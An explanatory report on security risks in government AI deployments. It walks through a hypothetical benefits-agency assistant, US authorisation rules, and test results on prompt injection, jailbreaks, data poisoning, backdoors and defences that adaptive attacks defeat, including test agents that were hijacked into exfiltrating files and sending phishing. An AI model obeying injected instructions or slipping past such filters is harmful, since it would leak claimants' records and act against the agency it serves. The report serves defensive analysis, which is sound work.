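# Attack surfaces of government AI systems and the rules that cover them

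## The parts of a government AI system and how it is authorised

A government AI system is a computer system in which a public body uses a trained model for part of its work, such as answering questions from the public, drafting letters or sorting claims. Many recent ones rely on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text it has received. The system also includes the servers that run the model, the databases and mailboxes that supply its input, and the accounts that staff and contractors hold on all of these. Its attack surface is every point where someone could enter the system, change it or take data out of it.

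Security specialists divide damage to a system into three kinds. A system loses confidentiality when information reaches people who have no right to it, integrity when someone alters information or the system's behaviour without authority, and availability when the people who depend on it cannot use it. AI complicates confidentiality because a model can combine individually harmless records into a sensitive answer. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* gives a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee of Broadcom, a company that sells security products. A military organisation lets an AI system read its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, all properly protected. A user asks which units will probably struggle over the next 60 days, and the system produces an assessment of weak points that no single document contained.

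US agencies now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" in websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, under an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). They need not revise older documents. The order's stated reason is that current systems far exceed what the old name described. *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, in the Hindustan Times, attributes the change to a wish to improve the technology's poor public standing.

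### How much government uses AI

The best public figures on use come from GenAI.mil, the platform through which the US Defense Department (now styled the Department of War) gives its staff commercial AI tools. The department opened it in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and on 31 August 2026 it added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, from Elon Musk's AI company. MeriTalk, drawing on the Grok announcement, reported more than 1.7 million unique users out of more than 3 million personnel. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave the same total at a conference on 22 September and said that about half a million people seemed to use the tools almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Mazol said that roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration.

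Two days after that conference, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a much higher figure from a top department official. A platform cannot have more users in a week than it has ever had, so either the two officials counted different things or Mazol's total was out of date. The second is quite possible, since the department had already published 1.7 million three weeks earlier. But a Department of War notice from June gave 1.6 million, and growth of 100,000 over the summer makes a jump past 2 million in September look steep, even with two well-known chatbots newly added, so 1.7 million is the safer figure.

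Civilian agencies buy much the same models through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing body. Its OneGov programme negotiates government-wide deals with suppliers including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Under its deal, OpenAI charges agencies no seat or licence fee and takes half off eligible usage. GSA also runs USAi, which has let federal staff try models from several providers since August 2025, according to MeriTalk. The public can now use these models directly too, through America.gov, a portal the administration opened on 29 September that uses Gemini and Grok to answer plain-language questions about government services. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the portal should handle passport renewals and Medicare enrolment later in the year. Carrying out these transactions, rather than only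 giving information, would give attackers more to target.

### One invented system and its five parts

A hypothetical benefits agency receives more email than its caseworkers can answer. It licenses a commercial language model, runs it in a part of a cloud provider's network reserved for government customers, and hires a contractor to adapt it using past cases. When a claimant emails to say that she has moved house and now works fewer hours, the system finds her case file and the rules that apply, drafts a reply and changes the address on her record. A caseworker approves any change to her payments.

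**The model.** The model weights, a very large file of learned numbers, determine how the model behaves, and anyone who copies them has the model. In most commercial arrangements the developer keeps the weights, and the agency only sends text and gets text back. A thief would want the weights in order to run the model without paying, remove its safeguards or look for its weaknesses in private. An attacker who can't steal the weights can still try prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions. This assistant is exposed to such attempts because it accepts text from anyone who knows the agency's email address.

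**The training pipeline.** The training pipeline is the data, code and steps that produce a model. The developer ran most of this one before the agency was involved, on data that the agency cannot inspect. The contractor then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. These were old emails and the decisions that caseworkers made on them, used to shift the model's weights towards the agency's way of working. Someone who can alter those examples can teach the model to misbehave, which is called data poisoning. If the misbehaviour stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears, such as a certain phrase in a claim, it is called a backdoor. The examples could also be stolen, since they are real case files on a contractor's machines. Data can also leak if a developer trains its next model on what government staff type. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access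 to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that data from the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT stays within the service's own environment and is not used for training.

Retrieval does a similar job without any training. When a question arrives, the system searches a store of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. The Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, works from a curated knowledge base of approved procedures and guidance. The Department of War launch notice for Gemini on GenAI.mil lists retrieval and also grounding in Google Search, so some of the model's input comes from web pages that outsiders wrote. The agency would own the benefits assistant's document store. An attacker who could edit the rulebook in that store would change the assistant's answers the same day, without changing the model.

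**The inference infrastructure.** Inference means running a trained model to answer a request. It takes servers with specialised chips, software that queues requests and loads the weights, and a network in front. The cloud provider runs the buildings and machines, and either the provider or the model developer runs the serving software. Requests usually have to be readable while the model processes them, so an attacker who gets in here can read claimants' emails as they pass through, and perhaps steal the weights as well. Other attackers may only want to use the expensive chips for their own computing, or to take the service down on the day payments go out. Agencies can also use the wrong infrastructure by accident. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* requires every API request to go through a designated government route to be compliant, so a programmer who leaves the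 ordinary commercial address in the code sends agency data outside the approved service.

**The API integration.** An application programming interface (API) is a fixed set of requests that one program can make to another for data or actions. The benefits assistant needs API connections to the mailbox, the document store and the case records. The connection to the case records makes the assistant an AI agent, meaning a model that takes actions through tools. The agency owns these connections, and the contractor probably wrote them. An attacker wants to use them to trigger an action, such as putting a new bank account on someone else's claim or sending a copy of another claimant's file in a reply.

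Agents are already common in government. Pentagon staff had built 100,000 of them on GenAI.mil by the spring, according to an official Harper cites, and the June notice reported hundreds of thousands. Neither figure separates agents that summarise documents from agents that can change records, a difference that matters a great deal for security.

**Human access.** Caseworkers, system administrators, the contractor's engineers and the developer's support staff can each access some part of the assistant. An attacker may try to steal their passwords or recruit one of them. They can also break rules by mistake when no software enforces them. The Navy permits controlled unclassified information (sensitive material below the level of secrecy) on GenAI.mil but prohibits personal and health information, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*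 (2026). Unless software filters every prompt, that prohibition depends on each user remembering it. A benefits agency could not adopt the same rule, because its assistant needs personal information to do its job.

*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the research organisation RAND, instead divides the system by time into design, development, deployment and operation. It lists fifteen families of safeguards, eleven of which, including access control, supply chain security and logging, appear in all four stages. Dividing the system by parts shows more clearly who has to do the work. Four organisations run this modest assistant, and the agency depends on all of them. Dividing security duties between a provider and its customer is usually called shared responsibility.

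### How a US agency approves a system

The approval process is older than language models, and agencies use it for payroll databases and chatbots alike. It is based on the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which updated a 2002 law. FISMA makes each agency head responsible for protecting the agency's information in proportion to the risk, including on systems that contractors run for the agency. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, provides the technical detail.

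An agency begins by asking how bad a failure would be. It rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability separately: low for a limited harm, moderate for a serious one, high for a severe or catastrophic one. The system as a whole then takes the highest of the three ratings:

system impact level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

A leak of the benefits assistant's case files would seriously harm claimants, so confidentiality is rated moderate. Integrity is also moderate, because false changes to records could stop or misdirect payments. Availability is low, because caseworkers could answer the mail themselves if the assistant went down for a day. The system takes the highest of the three ratings, so it is moderate overall. If the files included the addresses of people hiding from violent partners, a leak could get them killed, so confidentiality and the whole system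 would be rated high.

The impact level determines a starting set of security controls from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, and the agency then adjusts that set. A security control is a required safeguard with an identifier. AC-6, least privilege, limits each user and program to the access its task needs. Under AC-6, the assistant's account might open one claimant's file at a time and edit the address but not the bank details. SI-4 requires system monitoring (SI stands for System and Information Integrity and predates the new name for AI). NIST wrote these controls for information systems in general. It is now developing adapted versions, called control overlays, in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project that specifically covers training data, model weights and configuration settings. The benefits assistant would fit two of the five use cases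 NIST proposes, the language-model assistant and the single agent.

The agency also has to set the system's authorization boundary, which contains the components for which one official accepts the security risk. Here the agency would probably include its own cloud account, the document store, the connecting code and the staff accounts. The developer's model service and the provider's data centres would be outside the boundary, as external services with their own paperwork. This kind of boundary suits AI badly because text from outside it can change what the system does.

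Assessors then test whether the controls work. The authorizing official, a senior manager in the agency, receives their report, a security plan and a dated list of weaknesses still to fix. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the official signs an authorization to operate (ATO), possibly with conditions. An ATO is a decision to accept a stated level of risk, so a system can have a valid ATO and still have known flaws. The agency then begins continuous monitoring, in which it scans for vulnerabilities, reviews logs, installs patches and reassesses the system when something important changes.

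The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which GSA runs, assesses a cloud service once and lets many agencies reuse the evidence, so that hundreds of teams don't each have to examine the same data centres. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API had reached the Moderate level through FedRAMP 20x, a newer route that relies more on automated checks. According to the company, agencies receive the assessment evidence and a statement of who is responsible for what, but each agency still makes its own authorisation decision. In the benefits example, the agency could rely on the evidence for the model service and the cloud, but it would be responsible for the mailbox, the link to the case records, the contractor's work and its own staff.

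The Pentagon rates cloud services on a separate scale that also uses the term "impact level". Its numbers do not correspond to low, moderate and high, so an agency cannot infer one rating from the other. The Department of War accredited ChatGPT Mil at Impact Level 5, for controlled unclassified information.

An assessment covers a service at one point in time, and model services change quickly. The newest model that OpenAI named in its April announcement was GPT-5.5. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that by early August agencies could use GPT-5.6 through the same FedRAMP-authorised service, weeks after one of the new models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack. OpenAI uses a change-notification process when it adds features to the authorised service, but an agency that built on the service in the spring would still have to judge whether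 the new model changed the risk its official had accepted.

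## Why a conventional security boundary does not contain an AI system

The authorization boundary in the benefits example depends on an old assumption that whatever crosses it from outside is data, and that the code inside determines what happens to that data. The assumption holds fairly well for ordinary database applications. Suppose the agency also runs a ten-year-old web form where claimants log in and change their address. The form can safely accept text from strangers, provided the programmers did their work properly, because nothing a stranger types can change the program. The email assistant now does much the same job, but it differs from the form in five ways that weaken the boundary.

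### Instructions and data in one stream

The form communicates with its database in SQL, a language for querying and changing records. An early version might have built each command by pasting the claimant's text between quotation marks in a line of SQL. A claimant who typed a quotation mark could end the data early, and the database would treat the rest of her text as part of the command. Attackers have used this technique, called SQL injection, for nearly 30 years to read or alter whole databases through harmless-looking fields. Parameterised queries prevent it. The program sends the command with a blank where the address belongs, and the database parses the command separately from the address. It then treats whatever fills the blank as a value, so a claimant's text can't run as a command, though she can still enter a false address.

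A language model has no such blank. The assistant's software joins the agency's instructions, the relevant rules, the case file and the claimant's email into one long text and splits it into tokens, the words or pieces of words from which the model predicts its reply. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to give the agency's instructions more weight, but the markers are only more tokens, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that no software enforces. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruitment system that scores CVs and a candidate who hides a sentence in his CV telling the system to approve him. David C wrote it for security professionals who, in his experience, often mistake prompt injection for a variant of SQL injection.

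*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's reference taxonomy of attacks on AI, describes the mixing of data and instructions as a flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection. David C agrees about the flaw but objects that the comparison will lead security teams to wait for an equivalent fix. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites because better defaults and parameterised queries spread.

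David C thinks that AI models may never have an equivalent of the parameterised query. A parameterised query gives a guarantee because the database follows a written grammar, so an engineer can show that a value never becomes a command. A model has no such grammar. Vassilev and colleagues add that the learning algorithms in wide use have no security proofs like those in cryptography, and that researchers have begun to publish impossibility results for some common defences. Engineers therefore adopt defences because they seem to work, and a new attack can undo them. Filters that block known phrases do worst, since an attacker can reword a request without limit. David C's claim is a judgement about current models, not a theorem, and someone may yet design a model that keeps instructions and data apart, but an agency that authorises a system this year can't count on that.

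### Learned behaviour and old data

When a web form accepts a postcode that it should reject, a programmer can find the faulty line, change it and rerun the tests. Even if nobody has read the whole program, a reviewer can trace any one decision back to its cause. Whether an AI assistant discloses a file depends on billions of weights acting together, so there is no faulty line to correct. The developer can retrain the model, and the agency can reword the assistant's instructions or add a filter, but any of these may also change replies that nobody meant to touch.

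Inspecting a model's files gives only limited protection against tampering. An agency can compute a checksum, a short number derived from a file's contents, to confirm that the weights it received are the ones the developer published. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) points out that such a check on data can't detect changes made before publication, and the same is true of weights. Vassilev and colleagues say that conventional scanning of model files manages some supply-chain risks, but that finding a backdoor in the weights takes new methods, which are still at the proposal stage. They also cite research in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning and safety training. So assessors mostly test a model from outside, and a test covers only the inputs they thought to try. Making a model more resistant to attack may also make it less accurate on ordinary requests.

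A wrong address in the form's database misdirects one person's letters without affecting other claimants, but bad training data can change how a model treats everyone. Developers need so much text that they collect it from all over the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion weights. Some training sets circulate as lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy one of the listed domains and replace its pages. If the list's publisher also issues checksums, developers can detect pages that were replaced later, but not pages that were hostile from the start. All these pages are outside the agency's authorization boundary, though the agency could at least check the old case emails that its contractor used for fine-tuning.

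### A new model behind the same interface

The agency also buys its database software from a vendor, and a cloud provider may patch it overnight. The patch does not change the meaning of SQL, so a query for claims older than 60 days should return the same rows the next morning, and the agency's tests will fail if it does not. A language model's interface specifies only that text goes in and text comes out. When the provider replaces the model, every program that calls it keeps running, but the replies may change. An injected instruction that failed on the old model may work on the new one, or the reverse.

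The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to keep a registry of model versions that they have tested and approved, and to test each new version before use. An agency that runs its own copy of the weights can do that, but one that uses a hosted model needs the provider to announce changes and let customers stay on the old version while they test. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a comment sent to NIST by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, recommends that agencies repeat security testing after every significant model update. Neither organisation gives an example of a model change that opened a security hole.

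### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if it has more authority than the person making a request of it and that person can trick it into using that authority for them. David C argues that prompt injection is a confused deputy problem and that language models are "inherently confusable".

The web form is a deputy too, because its database account can read every claimant's record. Its code prevents the trick by taking the claimant's identity from her login and putting it into the query, so she can only request her own record. Suppose that the assistant's account can open any case file, and that someone sends it an email imitating an instruction from the agency to include another claimant's file in the reply. The model may then request that file. If it does, the case-records system allows the request because the assistant's account has permission, and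 the file goes out in the reply. Every access check worked as its designers intended, but none of them checked who had written the text that led to the request.

The same problem arises when a caseworker asks a general-purpose assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The assistant has the caseworker's permissions and may use them to follow instructions from anyone who wrote to her. Vassilev and colleagues note that the person harmed is often the user.

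The usual remedy is to limit the deputy to what the requester could do alone. David C quotes a version for language models, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which says that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. At the benefits agency, the surrounding software would open only the sender's own file while an outsider's email is in the model's input. Ordinary code enforces this limit, so the wording of the email can't change it. This is the closest equivalent to a parameterised query for language models. It protects other people's records but not the content of the reply, and it makes the assistant less useful, because it could no longer look up a spouse's claim to answer a question about a joint one. David C suggests that if an agency can't accept the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use for a language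 model.

### How NIST and MITRE sort the attacks

Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive systems, which sort or score things, from generative ones, which produce text or images. They classify attacks on each type by four properties.

- **Stage.** Attacks happen during training or after deployment.
- **Goal.** The attacker wants to break availability, integrity or privacy, which here includes the secrecy of the model itself. For generative systems there is a further goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets round restrictions that the owner placed on the output.
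- **Access.** Against a generative system, the attacker may control some of the training data, the model's weights, or the documents and web pages that the model reads, or may simply be able to send queries.
- **Knowledge.** In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the system, in a black-box attack little or nothing, and gray-box attacks lie between.

The email that asks for another claimant's file is therefore a deployment-stage attack on privacy. The attacker controls a document that the model reads and needs no inside knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) and list it under availability, integrity and privacy, because attackers can use the same method against all three. Other bodies have begun to use the identifiers, including the Australian Signals Directorate, which labels its list of supply-chain risks with them. The identifiers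 should be checked before use, because NIST has said since June 2025 that a page of the index in Vassilev and colleagues contains an error. The categories will probably shape American controls as well, since NIST's overlay project, then called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), listed the taxonomy as its only directly related publication.

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, sorts attacks by what the attacker does at each step. Its ATLAS catalogue, modelled on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of conventional intrusions, groups techniques (specific methods) under tactics (the aim of a step, such as getting in or taking data out). MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Injection* reproduces the ATLAS entry for prompt injection, which has direct, indirect and triggered forms. A triggered injection takes effect on a later user action or system event.

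Several ATLAS entries together describe an attack on the benefits assistant from start to finish. The attacker finds out which tools the assistant can use (Discover AI Agent Configuration), sends an email with hidden instructions (LLM Prompt Injection, indirect form), and gets the assistant to pull passages from its document store (Data from AI Services) and email them out (Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation). The easiest step for a defender to block is probably the last one. If ordinary code sends every reply to the address on the claimant's file, the stolen passages never reach a stranger.

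Neither catalogue uses the five parts of a system, so some of the placements below are debatable.

| Part | Attack classes in the NIST taxonomy | What the attacker needs | Techniques in MITRE's catalogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Direct prompting, including jailbreaks; extraction of the prompt, the training data or the model | Ability to send queries | LLM Prompt Injection (direct) |
| Training pipeline | Data poisoning, backdoor poisoning, model poisoning | Control of some training data, or of the weights | AI Supply Chain Compromise |
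| Inference infrastructure | Requests that force heavy computation; model extraction through hardware side effects | Ability to send queries, or access to the hardware | Mostly conventional intrusion, in ATT&CK |
| API integration | Indirect prompt injection, poisoned document stores, compromise of connected resources | Control of something the model reads | LLM Prompt Injection (indirect), Poisoned AI Agent Tool, AI Agent Context Poisoning |
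| Human access | Injected text that persuades a user to reveal information | Control of something the model reads | Mostly conventional account theft, in ATT&CK |

The rows for infrastructure and human access are thin because Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave attacks on the underlying platform to conventional security taxonomies. An agency that used the NIST taxonomy as its only checklist would not check for stolen administrator passwords.

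### Extending existing practice or replacing it

Those thin rows suggest that AI changes less than the five differences imply, and many officials hold that view. In guidance written with the US National Security Agency and six other foreign agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate concludes that most risks to AI infrastructure and hardware mirror conventional ones because the equipment is broadly similar, and advises organisations to treat it like any other technology. Specialised chips do add drivers and firmware that an attacker could target. The Atlantic Council (2025), another Washington think tank, recommends mapping the data in the AI supply chain to existing security practice, but accepts that some of the risks are specific to AI.

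Even the people who worry most about agents mostly want to amend the existing rules. FDD argues that federal frameworks assume software that only executes predefined instructions, and it lists gaps in SP 800-53's controls on access, identity, audit and supply chains. But it also says that these frameworks must be the starting point, and that most failures of AI agents are failures of authority, in which someone let the agent do something it should never have been able to do. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* describes a report from the non-profit Center for Internet Security that treats prompt injection as an inherent weakness. The report still recommends familiar controls: least privilege, an inventory of what the AI can reach, human approval for sensitive actions, and regular log reviews.

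Conventional security works well for much of the benefits assistant system. Network segmentation and timely patching protect the servers, strong logins protect the staff accounts, and encryption and a sound contract protect the old case files on the contractor's machines. Least privilege also limits what a hijacked assistant can do. As long as its account can't edit bank details, no email can make it redirect a payment.

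The address change also has a simpler weakness. The web form required a login, but the assistant acts on an email, and anyone can forge a sender's name. The agency has moved a sensitive action to a channel that doesn't check identity, a mistake that a competent reviewer would catch without knowing anything about language models.

The caseworker's approval step is harder to secure. She approves changes to payments after reading a summary that the model wrote from the claimant's email and attachments. Someone who plants instructions in an attached medical report doesn't need access to the payment system if they can make the summary mislead her. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such distortions may not be obvious to the user. The logs would also look normal, showing an authorised account opening a permitted file and a caseworker approving a change. To reconstruct what happened, the agency would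 have to keep the full text of the model's inputs and outputs, as David C suggests, and it would then have another store of claimants' private letters to protect.

The existing controls are necessary and provide most of the protection this system needs, but they need one addition. Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating the model as an untrusted component, which here means that the agency distrusts something at the centre of its own security boundary. This is a large extension of old practice, because every action the model can trigger then needs a check that doesn't depend on the model. The extra checks are probably worth the trouble for routine address changes. But if the files include addresses that claimants must keep secret for their safety, an assistant that reads those files and also answers mail from strangers is a bad design, and the authorizing official should refuse it.

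### What threat analysis leaves out

The argument above rests on reasoning about how the parts fit together and on demonstrations that particular attacks are possible. It does not establish how often attacks occur or succeed. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced a maturity label that gives some indication of occurrence. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in at least one real incident.

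The size of the catalogue is a poor measure of danger either way. ATLAS held 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025, and 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques by November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. The training company EC-Council has since reported 170 techniques, which probably includes sub-techniques. Much of the growth came from organised effort, so the catalogue would have grown in those months even without new attacks. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit a project with sixteen companies, among them Microsoft and JPMorganChase, with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

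Exposure to attacks is easier to measure than their frequency. Help Net Security cites a 2025 survey of 51 state and territorial chief information officers, in which 82% reported that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. The number of attempted attacks on those systems is unknown. A technique that MITRE marks as realized may have been used only once, against one company, on a model that is no longer in use. The benefits agency therefore can't use the label to predict whether it will receive one hostile email a year or a hundred a day.

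## Controlled tests of attacks on the model

The benefits agency can't know in advance how many hostile emails it will receive, but it can use experiments to estimate how often one would work. In a controlled test, researchers choose a model, a task and a set of attacks, run the attacks in a simulated environment and count the successes. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or targets on which an attack achieves its aim. An attacker who gets the case file on the 100th attempt against a single target has a success rate of 1% by attempts and 100% by targets.

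### Jailbreaks, injections and evasion

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get past restrictions that the developer or the agency placed on the model, for example by coaxing a public chatbot into writing a phishing email it would normally refuse to write. Prompt injection usually harms the user instead, and testers often call it hijacking when the model is an agent with tools. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that NIST and others have found that no AI system can be fully secure.

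Evasion is an older attack on models that sort or score things. Suppose the agency also uses a classifier to score claims for fraud. A dishonest claimant could change details that would not matter to a human reader, such as the order of entries or the wording of a job title, until the score drops below the threshold for investigation. An attacker with a copy of the classifier's weights can calculate which small change moves the score most. Evasion also affects language models, because agencies often put a classifier in front of them to catch hostile text, and an attacker can try to get past both the classifier and the language model.

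### Why the choice of attack matters so much

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests AI models. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, used AgentDojo, a free test suite from ETH Zurich. In AgentDojo, an agent gets an ordinary task, such as answering a question about someone's calendar, and comes across data containing an attacker's instructions. CAISI ran the agent on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks.

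The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model using a random selection of the office tasks, and tested them on tasks they had not used to write the attacks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. It also worked in AgentDojo's simulated travel, banking and Slack environments, so a real attacker might not need to know exactly what an agency's staff ask their assistant to do.

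In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Against each one they used an adaptive attack, which changes in response to the defence. A program proposed attack texts, scored the results, kept the best and revised them over many rounds. They also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

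| Defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark off text with special delimiters; repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% for both, against as little as 1% with the benchmark's fixed attacks |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt | 98% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on sample injections | 96%, against a reported 2% |
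| StruQ | Trains the model on sample injections | Success in every case tested |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on sample jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier flags hostile text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier flags hostile text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret word | Model did the attacker's task about as accurately as with no defence |
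| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and flags tool calls that recur | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because they tested each defence on its own benchmark. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and when their search program attacked a classifier, it received the classifier's confidence score after every try. Someone emailing the benefits agency would not get that score, but could buy the same classifier and practise on it. The human contestants had limited information and still broke every defence they attacked. On a selected subset of cases, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants together succeeded every time.

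An agency may still have reason to keep its classifiers, which Nasr and colleagues think stop some careless attackers and cost little to install. But classifiers strict enough to catch subtle attacks also flag more harmless text, which at a benefits agency means claimants' letters.

### Public competitions

Some testers offer prizes to the public because a research team can think of only so many attacks. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in attacking AI, put 22 models into 44 simulated deployments, such as a shopping assistant and a medical records assistant. UK AISI and several developers sponsored the contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (3.4%) made an agent break its rules. The paper gives a higher average, 12.7%, because it divides successes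 by user sessions, and a session can presumably contain several attempts.

Attacks hidden in documents and other outside data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, and attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7%. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The benefits assistant reads outside documents and takes actions, so the higher rates apply to it.

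The organisers then chose 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attack per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. After ten attacks per scenario, most models had failed in nearly every scenario. The replay imitates a criminal who has bought a list of proven attacks.

Gray Swan ran another contest in late 2025, limited to indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. Of the attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The overall rate was similar in the earlier contest, but the models, the scenarios and the definition of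 success had all changed, so the similarity doesn't show that security stayed the same.

Attack success rates differed widely between models. Attacks worked in 0.5% of attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of attempts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Scores on a test of scientific knowledge predicted these differences poorly (a correlation of −0.31, which could be due to chance). CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that such comparisons can help buyers choose a model. That seems right, given the 17-fold difference in success rates between these two models.

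Attacks also carried over from strong models to weak ones. The 44 collected attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks collected from one of the weakest models worked on Opus 4.5. An email attack that works on an agency's main model will probably also work on the cheaper model it keeps as a backup.

The percentages may overstate or understate what a real attacker would achieve. Participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote their attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. Most outsiders know less, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. But the rates are averages over all participants, and a few skilled people contributed a disproportionate share. One of them working alone would presumably do better than the average.

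### Many attempts at a small chance

An attacker whose email fails can send another one. If every try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then one try fails with probability 1 − p and all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So

P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try is independent and succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success in k = 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, the chance over 100 tries is about 39%, and an attacker needs 139 tries for an even chance of at least one success. At a rate of 8.5%, the attacker needs eight tries for an even chance.

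If each hostile email has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the benefits agency will probably go a century without a successful attack if it receives one a year. If it receives a hundred a day, the chance of at least one success is 39% on the first day and 92% by the end of a five-day week.

By the same formula, p has to be about one in a million to keep the chance of any success below 1% over 10,000 hostile emails. When n independent attempts all fail, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that p is below roughly 3/n. Demonstrating a rate of one in a million would therefore take about three million failed attempts in a row, more than the total number of attempts in the 2025 contest across all 22 models.

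Real attempts are not independent draws at one fixed probability, and using the average success rate for p overstates the risk when some attacks don't work. CAISI tested five malicious tasks and hijacked the agent 57% of the time on average. When it repeated each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%, whereas the formula with p = 57% predicts practically 100%. The likely reason for the gap is that the tasks had very different success rates, and CAISI did find large differences between them. For example, invented single-try rates of 100%, 100%, 60%, 25% and 0% average 57%. After 25 tries, the first four tasks would almost certainly have succeeded and the last never would, which gives 80%.

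The formula understates the risk when the attacker learns from failures. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, which suggests a steady success rate. For several models, however, successes sometimes rose faster, probably after someone found a good method and reused it. Four of the five broadest attack templates each came from a single person, and the most general worked in 21 of 41 scenarios. Blocking a sender after three suspicious emails lowers the risk unless the attacker has more addresses.

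Agencies also share models. If fifty of them run the same one, an attack email that works against it may succeed at all fifty at once, but the formula would treat the outcome at each agency as independent.

### Comparing models, and the tests of 2026

CAISI also compares models across countries, as the Trump administration directed in its AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, covers tests of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four from OpenAI and Anthropic. Agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those running on US frontier models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94%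 of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

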